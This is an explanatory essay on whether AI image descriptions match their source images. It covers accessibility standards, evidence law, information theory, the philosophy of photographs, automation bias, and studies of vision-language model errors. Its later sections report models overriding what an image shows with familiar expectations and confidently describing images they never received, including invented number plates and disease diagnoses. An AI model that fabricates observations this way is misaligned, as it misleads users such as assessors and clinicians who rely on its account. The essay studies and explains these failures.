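# Does an AI's description of an image match what a person would see? Checking AI summaries against the original evidence

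## What is being compared: looking at a picture and reading about it

An image description is a text about what a photograph, scan or video shows. Photo editors, radiologists and police officers have written such texts for generations. In the 2020s, vision-language models, which are AI models that take images and text and produce text, began to write them too, within seconds and for almost any picture. Many people now read the model's description and never look at the picture. Whether this serves them well depends on how accurate the model is, what the reader wanted to know, and what she can do if she doubts the answer.

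In an invented photograph of a road junction, taken a few seconds after a collision, a silver car stands just past the stop line, a bicycle lies on its side by the front bumper, and the traffic light facing the car is red. A model produces the description "A silver car has stopped beside a fallen bicycle." This is true, but an insurance assessor who has only this description must decide who had right of way. The driver has told her that his light was green, and nothing in the description contradicts him. She may even count it in his favour, since she would expect a description of a crash to mention a red light. If she had looked at the photograph, she would have seen the red light and questioned the driver about it.

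The photograph would not have settled the case, because the light may have turned red just after the impact. But it was evidence against the driver's story, and the assessor decided without it. She was misled even though no statement was false.

### Three meanings of "equal"

Someone who calls the description equal to the photograph may mean that its statements are true, in that a person looking at the photograph would agree with each of them. They may mean something stronger, that the reader can answer her question as well from the text as from the picture. Or they may mean that she can check the statements, either by looking at the photograph herself or in some other way that does not depend on the same model.

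In the junction example, a description can be true, sufficient or checkable without being all three. The silver-car sentence is true but insufficient for deciding right of way. Suppose the model had written instead: "A silver car has stopped past the stop line beside a fallen bicycle, and the light facing the car is red." The assessor could then put the same questions to the driver. This description is true and sufficient, but if she has only the text, or is blind, she cannot check whether "red" should be "green". A false description can also be easy to check. If "The light facing the car is green" appears directly beside the photograph, any sighted reader can catch the mistake in a second or two, though she may not bother to.

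Truth, in this sense, depends only on the text and the picture, so a developer can measure it before anyone reads the text. Sufficiency also depends on the reader's question. The original sentence is enough for a reader who wants to know whether the car was silver. Whether a reader can check the text depends on her eyesight, her access to the file and how much time she has. Because an accuracy score measures only truth, a model with an excellent score may still produce texts that fail a particular reader.

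People who write web accessibility standards have long had to decide when a text is an adequate substitute for a picture. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the main guidelines on making web pages usable by disabled people. Its *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* explains the requirement that a picture must have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". What counts as adequate therefore depends on how the picture is used. One of the document's examples is a photograph of two leaders shaking hands. In a news story about a summit, a sentence naming the two leaders and mentioning the handshake is enough. On a website about the finer points of diplomacy, the text for the same photograph needs to include the date, the room, the leaders' expressions and the names of the other people present.

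In another W3C example, a site shows live pictures from traffic cameras around a city, and the text alternative for each is little more than "traffic web camera". The site also provides a table of travel times, updated every two minutes. A commuter choosing a route can use the table instead of the pictures, even though it doesn't describe anything in them. The table would be useless to someone trying to find out what happened to a cyclist at a junction.

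The guidance also lists common failures. One that fits the junction closely is a text alternative that leaves out information the image conveys by differences in colour. Another is failing to update the text after the picture has changed. W3C also accepts that text cannot replace some things. A written version of a hearing test would defeat the purpose of the test, and words cannot fully capture a symphony. In such cases W3C asks only for a label identifying the content, with more description where possible.

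### Who reads the text instead of the picture

Blind and low-vision people have the most obvious use for these texts. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, says they use AI to read print, describe photographs and scenes, and find out what is in a can. Some read financial or medical papers this way. Many cannot check the result by eye, so a reader may be holding the can and still be unable to compare it with the description. Sighted people use the same tools, mostly less often.

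A radiologist working from an AI-drafted report normally has the X-ray open next to it and can compare the two, but the doctor who ordered the X-ray may read only the finished report. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied radiologists who used AI drafts in live clinical care, over nearly 12,000 X-ray interpretations. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its "breakthrough device" designation to a commercial vision-language model that assesses chest X-rays and drafts the report, according to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*. The designation speeds up review but is not an approval.

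Police officers can use software that drafts their reports from body-camera recordings, and a prosecutor may well read the report without playing the recording. But people searching the web are by far the largest group who read AI summaries. Google's AI Mode answers a search with text written by a model, and according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), more than a billion people use it each month. Much of what such a tool condenses is text, so these readers are an imperfect comparison for the assessor. Like her, though, they have the short version in front of them and the source somewhere else.

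### From the scene to the reader's belief

Something can go wrong at six points between the junction and what the assessor believes about it, and the model's writing is only one of them.

| Step | What can fail | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Somebody alters it before anyone records it | A passer-by has moved the bicycle to the pavement |
| Recording | The framing, angle or timing excludes a fact | The photographer cuts off the traffic light, or presses the button after it has changed |
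| What the model receives | Software shrinks or crops the picture, takes only some frames of a video, or fails to pass the file on | The red lamp shrinks to a few pixels |
| Text | The model leaves out a fact that the reader needs, or adds one that the picture does not support | The text has no mention of the light, or has it green |
| Reader | She infers more than the text supports | She takes silence about the light to mean that there was nothing to report |
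| Check | She does not look, cannot look, or looks for the wrong thing | She confirms that the car is silver and the bicycle has fallen, and closes the file |

Checking the text against the photograph can reveal errors in the text and, if the assessor has the full-size original, problems with the image the model received. It is less useful for establishing what happened in the crash, because it can't reveal what the photograph left out. If the photographer cut off the traffic light, the text will still match the photograph, and the assessor will need a witness, a second photograph or the signal's timing log.

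### Terms

A *primary source* is the original photograph, scan, recording or document that a text is about, and a *summary* is a shortened account of any such source. Philosophers who write about testimony and photographs still argue over what the old distinction between a source and a text about it amounts to, but American federal courts have a working version. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 1002. Requirement of the Original* (2015), a party who wants to prove what a photograph contains must produce the photograph, unless another rule or a statute makes an exception. The committee notes to the rule separate the contents of a record from the event itself. A bystander who saw a red light can testify to it without a photograph, but a person who has only seen a photograph of the light would normally have to produce the photograph to testify to the colour it shows. The committee thought that offers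 of testimony about a photograph's contents were "most unusual".

Under Rule 1003, a faithful copy is generally as good as the original because the method of copying ensures accuracy. A model's description is not produced by such a method, and is closer to testimony from someone who has seen a photograph that the court has not. The requirement for an original is less strict for expert interpretation. Courts have often demanded the original X-ray, but they can admit a staff radiologist's written interpretation as part of the hospital's records. The committee writing in the 1970s did not have to consider whether a model's reading of an X-ray deserves similar treatment.

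A *hallucination* is a statement in the description that the source does not support. The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) count an answer as hallucinated if it is inaccurate "or more specific than it should be, given the provided image". Miscounting objects and misreading visible text qualify. So does the caption "This is a beach in Thailand" under a picture of a beach that could be anywhere, although "This is a street in Paris" is a fair inference if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. A hallucination can therefore be true, since the beach may really be in Thailand. "The driver ran a red light" may also accurately describe the collision, but a photograph of a stationary car does not establish it.

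*HalLoc* (2025), a project for locating hallucinations down to the individual words, sorts them into four types. In a description of the junction, a pedestrian who is not there would be an object hallucination. Getting the colour of the light or the car wrong would be an attribute error. Putting the bicycle underneath the car would be a relationship error, and placing them both in a car park would be a scene error. Some of these errors matter much more than others, and the assessor could tolerate a mistake about the car's colour.

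An *omission* is a fact that the source shows and the reader needs, but that the description leaves out. Any description of the junction leaves out nearly everything, including the clouds and the state of the road markings, but most of these details are not omissions because the reader doesn't need them. The missing red light is an omission for the assessor, but not for a reader who is only sorting photographs by the colour of the car.

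Papers use these terms differently, which can be confusing. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) treats omission as a kind of hallucination, and its example is a model that answers "no" when asked whether there is a spoon in a picture that contains one. By the definitions above, that answer is a hallucination, because it is a statement that the picture contradicts. Saying nothing about the spoon would be an omission if the reader needed to know about it. The distinction matters because a reader can check a denial against the picture, but has no statement to check if the spoon is never mentioned.

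*Verification* means comparing a statement with the primary source, or with other evidence if the reader cannot inspect the source. A blind reader might ask a sighted friend, for instance. Because verification starts from a statement, it is much better at catching hallucinations than omissions. When the assessor checks the sentence about the silver car, she can confirm the car, its colour, the bicycle and its position without finding an error. To discover that the sentence omits the red light, she has to look at the photograph with her own question in mind, which is most of the work the description was supposed to save her.

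The last term, *automation bias*, concerns the reader. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report for NASA on automated aids in aviation and elsewhere. People make an *error of omission* when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make an *error of commission* when they follow the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite other information that contradicts it. The assessor who never learns of the red light has made an error of omission. If the text described the light as green and she cleared the driver because of it, that would be an error of commission, whether she never opened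 the photograph or glanced at it and trusted the text anyway. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, also attributes both kinds of error to automation bias.

An omission by the model is therefore separate from an error of omission by the reader, despite the similar names. The model can leave out the light and the assessor can still find it. For the medical case, *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts that, because of automation bias, clinicians will not independently recover a finding the model leaves out. That prediction comes from older research on automated advice, where checking was in one way easier. Skitka's volunteers, in a simulated flight task, had reliable gauges on the same screen as the automated aid, while a reader of a description often has no independent evidence in view.

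The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, at least for systems it classes as high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 requires providers to deliver these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output. This wording best fits errors of commission, where the output contains something to distrust. The assessor could be fully aware of the tendency, reread the silver-car sentence with suspicion, and find nothing wrong with it.

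## What a true description leaves out

A person or machine describing a photograph always leaves out some of what it shows, and the reader has to decide what to make of the omissions. If the insurance assessor counts the description's failure to mention the light in the driver's favour, she is wrong about this collision, but her reasoning isn't silly.

### What silence is worth

Information theory sets a ceiling on how much a describer can pass on. If he works from the photograph alone, nobody can answer a question better from his text than an ideal viewer could from the photograph. This is the data-processing inequality. Let Q be the answer to the question (here, whether the light is red or green), X the image and T the text. Then

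I(Q;T) ≤ I(Q;X)

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality comes from splitting up what the image reveals about Q:

I(Q;X) = I(Q;T) + I(Q;X|T)

The last term is what somebody who had already read the text could still learn from the image, and it cannot be negative. When it is zero, the text omits nothing relevant to that question. For example, if the describer is reliable about colours, "The light facing the car is red" leaves out nearly everything in the photograph but keeps all the information about the colour of the light. The condition that the describer works from the photograph alone matters because someone who had also read the signal's timing log could write a text more informative than the picture.

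Now suppose that half of all photographs like this one show a red light and half show a green one, and that the describer mentions 80% of the red lights and none of the green ones. Out of 100 such photographs, he mentions the light in 40 of the 50 that show red. The other 60 descriptions leave it out, and 10 of those are of photographs with a red light. If an assessor reads a description that doesn't mention a light, the chance that the photograph shows a red one is therefore 10/60, or 1/6. The omission lowers the chance from 1/2 but doesn't rule out a red light.

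| How often the describer mentions a red light | Chance of red if the text is silent | Average information about the light (the photograph gives 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 bit |
| 80% of the time | 1/6 | 0.61 bits |
| Half the time | 1/3 | 0.31 bits |
| Never | 1/2 | 0 bits |

If a reader knows that a describer always mentions a red light, she can tell from his silence that the light was green. But the assessor can't tell which of the four wrote the silver-car sentence. She may have a fair idea of what a claims investigator would mention, having read hundreds of their notes, but a model's habits can change with its version and instructions.

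Dretske (1983) allowed for this dependence on the reader in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which summarizes his attempt to base a theory of knowledge on information theory. A chess player who learns that a knight is not on one square also learns where it is if she knows that other pieces occupy all but one of the other squares it could have reached. Someone without that knowledge learns only that the knight is not on the first square. But Dretske held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes that fact certain. A person who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red. By this standard, the assessor who puts the chance of green at five in six can reasonably bet on green but does not have the information that the light was green.

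### Pictures and statements

Even a careful description leaves out a lot, and Dretske (1981) gave a reason in *Sensation and Perception*. If a friend says that a cup has coffee in it, you learn nothing more specific about the cup. A photograph conveys the same fact, but only by showing roughly how much coffee there is, how dark it is and what shape the cup has. Dretske said that the sentence carries the fact in *digital* form and the photograph carries it in *analog* form. By analog, he meant that the signal also carries more specific information about the same thing, so even a picture from a digital camera counts as analog.

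A writer can state that two objects differ in size without saying which is larger, but anyone who draws them must make one larger. Similarly, a colour photograph of the junction that includes the lit signal shows which lamp is on, even if the photographer didn't care about it, while a writer who doesn't care can leave the signal out.

Dretske also thought that classifying things requires losing information. He imagined a speedometer connected to four tones, which tell a novice driver when to change gear. One tone covers every speed from 25 to 49 mph. The needle distinguishes 100 speeds, or about 6.6 bits, while that tone conveys 2 bits. The driver learns which gear to use because the tone doesn't distinguish 32 from 43. An assessor with a thousand photographs to sort also needs descriptions that leave out detail, but somebody chose the categories before she had her question. Similarly, a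 driver who wants to know whether she is doing between 30 and 35 cannot tell from the tones, although the needle shows it.

But a viewer does not always extract the information a picture contains. In another of Dretske's examples, a child with keen eyes looks at a daffodil and takes in more visual detail than her short-sighted teacher, but only the teacher knows it is a daffodil. Most patients looking at their own X-rays are in the child's position, and two sentences from a radiologist are more useful to them than the image. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares the text with what an ideal viewer could extract from the picture and so doesn't imply that every reader would do better with the picture.

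### Seeing it, or taking someone's word

If one assessor looks at a photograph and another reads a description of it, both may come to believe that the light was red, but philosophers disagree about whether they have the same kind of reason to believe it. Kendall Walton claimed in *Transparent Pictures* (1984) that people who look at photographs of their dead relatives literally see them, much as they would in a mirror. Cohen and Meskin set out his reasons in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*. If the relative had been smiling, the photograph would have looked different whatever the photographer believed, whereas a painter paints what he believes is there.

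Walton saw a difficulty in a machine that detects light and prints a description of the scene. Nobody's beliefs come between the scene and the description, yet reading the description is plainly not seeing the scene. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, points out that such machines now exist and revives Walton's neglected answer, which is that reading and seeing lead to different mistakes. A person looking at a photograph may confuse a house with a barn because they look alike, while a reader is more likely to confuse "house" with "horse" because the words are alike. This explains why reading differs from seeing, but it understates the risk to the reader. A vision-language model can also misidentify a house as a barn before it writes anything, so its reader is exposed to both kinds of mistake.

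*Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) defends Walton's literal claim. Cohen and Meskin reject it because they think seeing an object requires information about where it is in relation to the viewer. A mirror image changes as the viewer or the object moves, but a photograph stays the same when someone carries it across a room, so looking at it doesn't provide this information. They call photographs "spatially agnostic informants", meaning that people can learn from them how things look without being in a position to see those things.

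On their account, the weight people give to a photograph also depends on their belief that photographs in general carry this kind of information. An accurate portrait may carry as much, but viewers class it with other portraits and trust it less. Birdwatchers, however, trust the drawings in a field guide. If the same holds for texts, a reader will trust a model's description according to what she believes about such descriptions as a class. She may not be able to tell a careful description from a careless one by the same model just by reading them.

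The viewer has one clear advantage. *Photographically Based Knowledge* (2013) ranks photographs above handmade pictures as sources of knowledge. As Magnus recounts the argument, a painting can teach a viewer only what the painter knew, while a photograph can reveal something the photographer never noticed. The philosopher Catharine Abell gives the example of eBay shoppers, who search photographs for flaws that a drawing would leave out, by accident or on purpose. Whoever took the junction photograph may have been interested only in the bicycle and recorded the traffic light anyway. The viewer doesn't need anyone's word about the light, but she does have to trust someone that this is the right junction and that nobody has retouched the file. Magnus replies that such trust concerns the picture's history, which she can investigate.

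Unlike a viewer, a reader may also have a person who stands behind the statement. If a police officer wrote the description, the assessor can telephone him, ask whether he noticed the signal, and hold him to his answer. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's output justifies belief only where people accept responsibility for it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes a similar view of language models, which it says inherit "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". People can supply the missing responsibility. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) consider AI systems that generate "proxy assertions" on behalf of people, and an AI-drafted report signed by an officer seems to be an example, whether or not he has replayed the recording.

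One objection is that people believe thermometers, even though a thermometer can't take responsibility for its readings. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, finds problems both with treating beliefs acquired from conversational AI as instrument readings and with treating them all as testimony. He proposes classifying them by whether the reader takes the output at face value. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on the same debate, recommends treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, but only as a model for answering questions about knowledge.

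The comparison with instruments works reasonably well for what a description states. If a model has a good record on the colours of traffic lights, the assessor has grounds to believe it when it writes "red". The comparison works badly for omissions, because a thermometer always reports the same quantity, while a describer selects what to report. A good record on colours doesn't show how often the model mentions traffic lights at all. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that professionals may rely on an output only if the system is competent and the user has a practical ability to inspect and contest the output's basis. For a description of a photograph, this means the user must be able to inspect the photograph and contest the description against it.

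### Leaving out the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers give as much information as their hearers need and no more. Someone describing a church to a friend therefore won't add that people can sit on the chairs. Models learn largely from human writing, which omits much of what every writer takes for granted.

Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of this in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*. They used 40 unpublished photographs of everyday places and 15 tasks, from naming the objects to imagining the smells. Three tasks concerned *affordances*, the actions a place makes possible: what one could do there, where one could sit, and how to direct a blind person through it. They collected answers from 2,043 people and more than 3.2 million answers from 18 vision-language models, using three sets of prompts.

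Many of the tasks have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how closely the models' answers resembled people's. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers, which made it possible to compute a distance d between the model's answers and the human ones. They then rescaled it:

score = (d − L) / (U − L)

L is the typical distance between one person's answer and other people's answers about the same photograph. U is a high estimate of the distance between answers about different photographs. A model scores 0 if its answers are as close to people's as people's are to each other, and 1 if they are as far from people's as answers about a different photograph would be.

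The models scored about 0.18 worse on affordances than their average on the other four groups of tasks. Better prompts improved their answers about emotions and sensations but not about affordances, and newer models were no better at affordances than older ones. All 18 models are now well behind the best ones, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Grice's principle explains at most part of this. Rosenberg and colleagues searched two collections of image captions, each with 12 million entries, for words about affordances and equally common words about emotion. Emotion words made up 52% and 56% of the matches, against 36% in how-to articles on WikiHow. The researchers thought this difference too small to account for the gap. A much larger difference was that the captions almost never addressed the reader as "you". But how-to articles address the reader by convention, so this may reflect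 the genre more than what people find too obvious to mention. The researchers also consider whether a system must move about in the world to learn what a body can do there.

A follow-up experiment came close to a direct test of whether text can replace a picture. One of the researchers wrote new descriptions that spelled out the layout. A typical participant had described one photograph as a large church with wooden chairs at the front and a pulpit further back. The new version put the altar about 25 metres ahead, up two shallow stairs. Another 800 people then did the sitting and navigation tasks from these texts, without the photographs. Their answers about where to sit were almost the same as those of people who had seen the pictures, with a score of 0.04. Their directions for walking through the scene differed noticeably more, with a score of 0.18, even though the texts described the layout.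 The scores measure resemblance between answers, and nobody tried to follow the directions.

### More words

Longer descriptions might leave less out. Rosenberg and colleagues' models already wrote about four times as much as people did, averaging 56 words to people's 14, but with less variety for the length. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) separated length from content. They took 5,000 photographs with short captions by people and had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, lengthen each caption in two ways. One version only added padding, so that "There are three girls playing a video game together" became a sentence about "a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity". The other added details from other human captions of the same picture, such as the Nintendo Wii and its steering wheels.

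The researchers tested how well each text distinguished its photograph from the rest of a set of 5,000. They automatically scored the text's fit with every photograph and recorded where the right one ranked.

| Description | Average rank of the right photograph |
|---|---|
| Original human caption | 26.8 |
| Padded caption | 34.2 |
| Caption with added details | 12.2 |
| Model's own description, no length limit | 7.9 |

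Thirty people who compared the texts also preferred added detail to padding of the same length. The model's own descriptions were the longest and most specific, so longer descriptions can contain more information. But when told to be as concise as possible, the model wrote shorter descriptions that were slightly more specific still. A 200-character limit worked less well, and the right photograph ranked about ten places lower than it did with the request for concision.

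These ranks measure how well a description identifies its picture, but the assessor needs to know who had the right of way. The silver car's number plate would identify her photograph among millions without helping her decide that. To be sure the description mentions the traffic light, she would have to ask about it, or the describer would have to know that he was writing for someone who settles claims.

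### Looking again

In defense of descriptions, looking is selective too. In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?* (2007), Fei-Fei Li and colleagues flashed photographs for between 27 and 500 milliseconds and asked people to write down what they had seen. After the briefest flashes, people reported mostly shapes and patches of light and dark. With a little longer, they could name the kind of place and some of the objects. That is a lot to see in half a second, but still far less than the photograph contains.

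More time does not guarantee that people notice what matters. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, in *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), asked volunteers to count basketball passes in a video, and about half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, and experts are susceptible to it too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, after inserting a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty did not report the gorilla, and eye-tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

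An assessor who opens the photograph to estimate the damage to the bumper could miss the red light in the same way. So on a first look, she may do no better, or even worse, than someone reading a good description.

An assessor with a new question can go back to the photograph for details the description left out, just as a radiologist can go back to the scan and see the gorilla. Dretske observed that a shift of attention can draw a different fact from what the senses already supply, without any new information from the world. If the driver insists that his light was green, an assessor with the photograph can look at the signal, but one with only the text can't check, because its nine words cover only a silver car and a bicycle. If the model still has the file, she can ask it what colour the light was, but she would again be relying on its description.

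## How a model turns an image into text, and when it describes what is not there

When the assessor asks a model what colour the light was, its answer depends on how much of the photograph reached the model and how much the photograph influenced what it wrote. She cannot determine either from the answer alone.

### From pixels to words

A typical vision-language model joins a network that processes images to a language model, which produces text. Software may shrink the photograph first. Phones often take pictures 4,032 pixels wide, and in a design common around 2023, the software shrank them to fit a square 336 pixels across. That divided every length by 12, so lettering 24 pixels high, such as that on a distant number plate, became 2 pixels high and illegible. The software then cut the square into 576 patches, 24 across and 24 down, each 14 by 14 pixels.

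Next, a *vision encoder* converts each patch into a list of numbers. It also mixes information between patches (Lan, Walter and colleagues, *Seeing without Looking*, 2026), so the numbers for a red patch can reflect the signal housing around it. A further step, the projection, converts these lists into the form in which the language model receives words. Each converted patch is called an *image token*. The user's prompt also becomes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and in most designs the image and text tokens form one sequence.

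The language model then writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, and adds it to the sequence. If X is the image, P the prompt and w₁ to wₙ the tokens of the description, the probability of the whole description is

p(w₁, …, wₙ | X, P) = p(w₁ | X, P) × p(w₂ | X, P, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | X, P, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

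Every token can depend on the image, the prompt and the words so far, but the formula does not specify how much each one matters. After "The car has stopped at a red", the next word is almost certain to be "light", whatever the photograph shows. An early mistake also becomes part of the input for later words. If the first sentence wrongly calls the light green, the second is more likely to say that the driver has right of way.

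Current models receive much more detail than the 336-pixel design. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes 32-pixel patches and several levels of detail that app developers can choose from. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude models from version 4.7 on use 28-pixel patches, with a limit of 4,784 patches per image and 2,576 pixels on the longer side. Anthropic's software picks the largest size within both limits. The rules give roughly the following results for a photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels.

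| Design | Size after shrinking | Patches | Height of 24-pixel lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 336 × 252, plus padding to make a square | 576 | 2 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 384 | 192 | 3 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | 1,834 × 1,375 | 2,494 | 11 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 4,740 | 13 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail (the default) | 4,032 × 3,024 | 11,970 | 24 pixels |

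The same model can therefore receive a legible number plate or a grey smudge, and the assessor doesn't know which setting the app used. Both companies warn that their models can have trouble with small text and that counts may be approximate. Their models also don't receive the file's metadata, so the description can't include any time the camera recorded there, which would help the assessor match the photograph to the signal's timing log.

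### What the model expects

A *language prior* is a model's tendency, learned from its training text, to favor certain answers whatever the image shows. This tendency is often useful. If a bush hides some of a dog's legs, "four" is a better answer to how many legs the dog has than the number visible. But it causes errors when the picture is unusual.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* with altered pictures of familiar things. They used image generators to add a leg to animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed flags, chessboards and other well-known patterns in similar ways. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered versions, their counting accuracy averaged 17% overall and 2% for the animals. About three-quarters of their answers about the altered versions would have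 been right for the familiar ones.

Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by about 2 points, and telling them to double-check raised it by about 3. Removing the background raised it by 21 points, presumably because the models associate four stripes with Adidas less strongly when no shoe is visible. A few small open models trained to count or point at objects averaged 36% accuracy, so this kind of system can learn to do better.

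The encoder might have been at fault if it produced much the same numbers for five legs as for four. To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the numbers at one stage inside a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. This technique is called *probing*. They did the same with pictures of four or five plain rectangles.

| Where the information came from | Accuracy on animals | Accuracy on rectangles |
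|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 95% | 99% |
| After the projection | 91% | 98% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 50% | 66% |

The model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals, which left it no better than chance. Its last layer still contained the information needed for the right answer, but a probe can't show that the model could use that information. Since an image generator had added the fifth leg, the probe may also have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg itself. The rectangles needed no such editing, and the model's answers about them were still much less accurate than the information in the encoder would have allowed.

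In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each an ordinary image and an edited copy with an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most of the numbers small so that errors would not simply reflect the difficulty of counting. The 16 models averaged 91.6% correct on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. When people saw each picture for a few seconds, their majority answer was correct for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the edited ones. In 77% of their errors on edited pictures, the models gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right.

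The 17% and 49.5% scores come from tests with different pictures, so the gap between them does not measure progress. CounterCount also gave the models four answers to choose from, although they did almost as well without them, at 47%. GPT-5's score of 31% on Vo and colleagues' own pictures is a fairer comparison. Neither commercial model in CounterCount is its maker's strongest, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning before answering. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on the edited pictures rose by about 4 percentage points.

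CounterCount also helps to explain the errors. When the researchers replaced "parrot" with "animal" in a question, almost nothing changed. Recognizing the parrot in the picture, rather than reading its name in the question, apparently prompted the usual number. The term "language prior" is slightly misleading in that respect, since the image itself can trigger the expectation that overrides what it shows.

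The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the edit removed something, such as one leg out of four, and 22–36% of the time when it added something. This could be a problem for an insurance assessor, because crash damage often consists of a missing part, such as a torn-off wing mirror.

Alzahrani and colleagues also measured *attention*, the weight a model gives to each token when it produces the next one. In two open models, the image tokens covering the parts to be counted received 35% and 20% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing this attention improved accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, even with the best setting for each. Too little attention to these tokens seems to explain some of the errors, but the 3.3-point gain is small compared with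 a 42-point gap.

### Pictures that were never there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, March 2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, including medicine, geography and art, and sent them without the pictures to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models should have replied that there was no image, but on average they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers often add to prompts, most of the models did so 90–100% of the time.

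The researchers call such a description a *mirage*. Some mirages included specific number plates and expiry dates. If the assessor's upload fails without an error message, the model could give her the registration number of a car that appears in no photograph.

In medicine, the mirages were biased towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from five kinds of image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of skin, 200 times each, without supplying the image. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common answers, but diseases together were more common. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment.

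The models also did surprisingly well on standard tests without the images. Asadi and colleagues define a *mirage score* for a model on a given benchmark:

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images

On a benchmark of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 (44%) correctly without the images and 61.5% correctly with them. Its mirage score, the first accuracy divided by the second, was 0.71. Four leading models averaged between 0.7 and 0.8 across six benchmarks.

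These scores include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks, a model that got 75% right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 0.67. But luck does not fully explain the scores. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the same question without mentioning the missing image. They infer that when the model isn't told, it uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly.

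Researchers trained a text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, after removing the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, because many of the answers could be guessed from the wording of the questions and options. The result discredits the benchmark as a test of reading X-rays, and any comparison with doctors based on it, but it doesn't mean a text-only model could diagnose a patient.

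One response is to discard the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly this way, which left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscope questions fell from 61.5% to 15%, which is worse than the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The method itself probably causes part of this fall, because it also removes questions that the models got right by luck and so leaves a set on which their usual guesses are wrong.

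### When the image is present

There is good evidence that models use the images they receive, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Lan and colleagues tested seven open models on three benchmarks, one of which asks whether particular objects are in a photograph. Without the photographs, accuracy fell to near chance. The wording of "Is there a baseball glove in the image?" offers few clues to the answer, unlike the wording of many medical questions.

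But the models did not always use the relevant part of the image. When Lan and colleagues replaced the object in question with something unrelated, six models still answered "yes" for 27–63% of the edited pictures, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested the object, as a baseball player on a field suggests a glove.

Identifying a particular answer as a mirage is harder when the model did have an image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with two open models. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if it instead replied that it had no image. They then trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of answer from the model's internal activity while it had the image. For the larger model, a probe that compared matched pairs of answers was right 77% of the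 time, and one that judged answers singly was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The labels are only a stand-in for whether a model used the image, because it may use the image when it has one and still give the same answer without it. The researchers hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, a model may answer from the wording of the question alone, and in the other, it may form an internal representation of a picture it does not have. Discarding benchmark questions whose wording reveals the answer would help only with the first kind.

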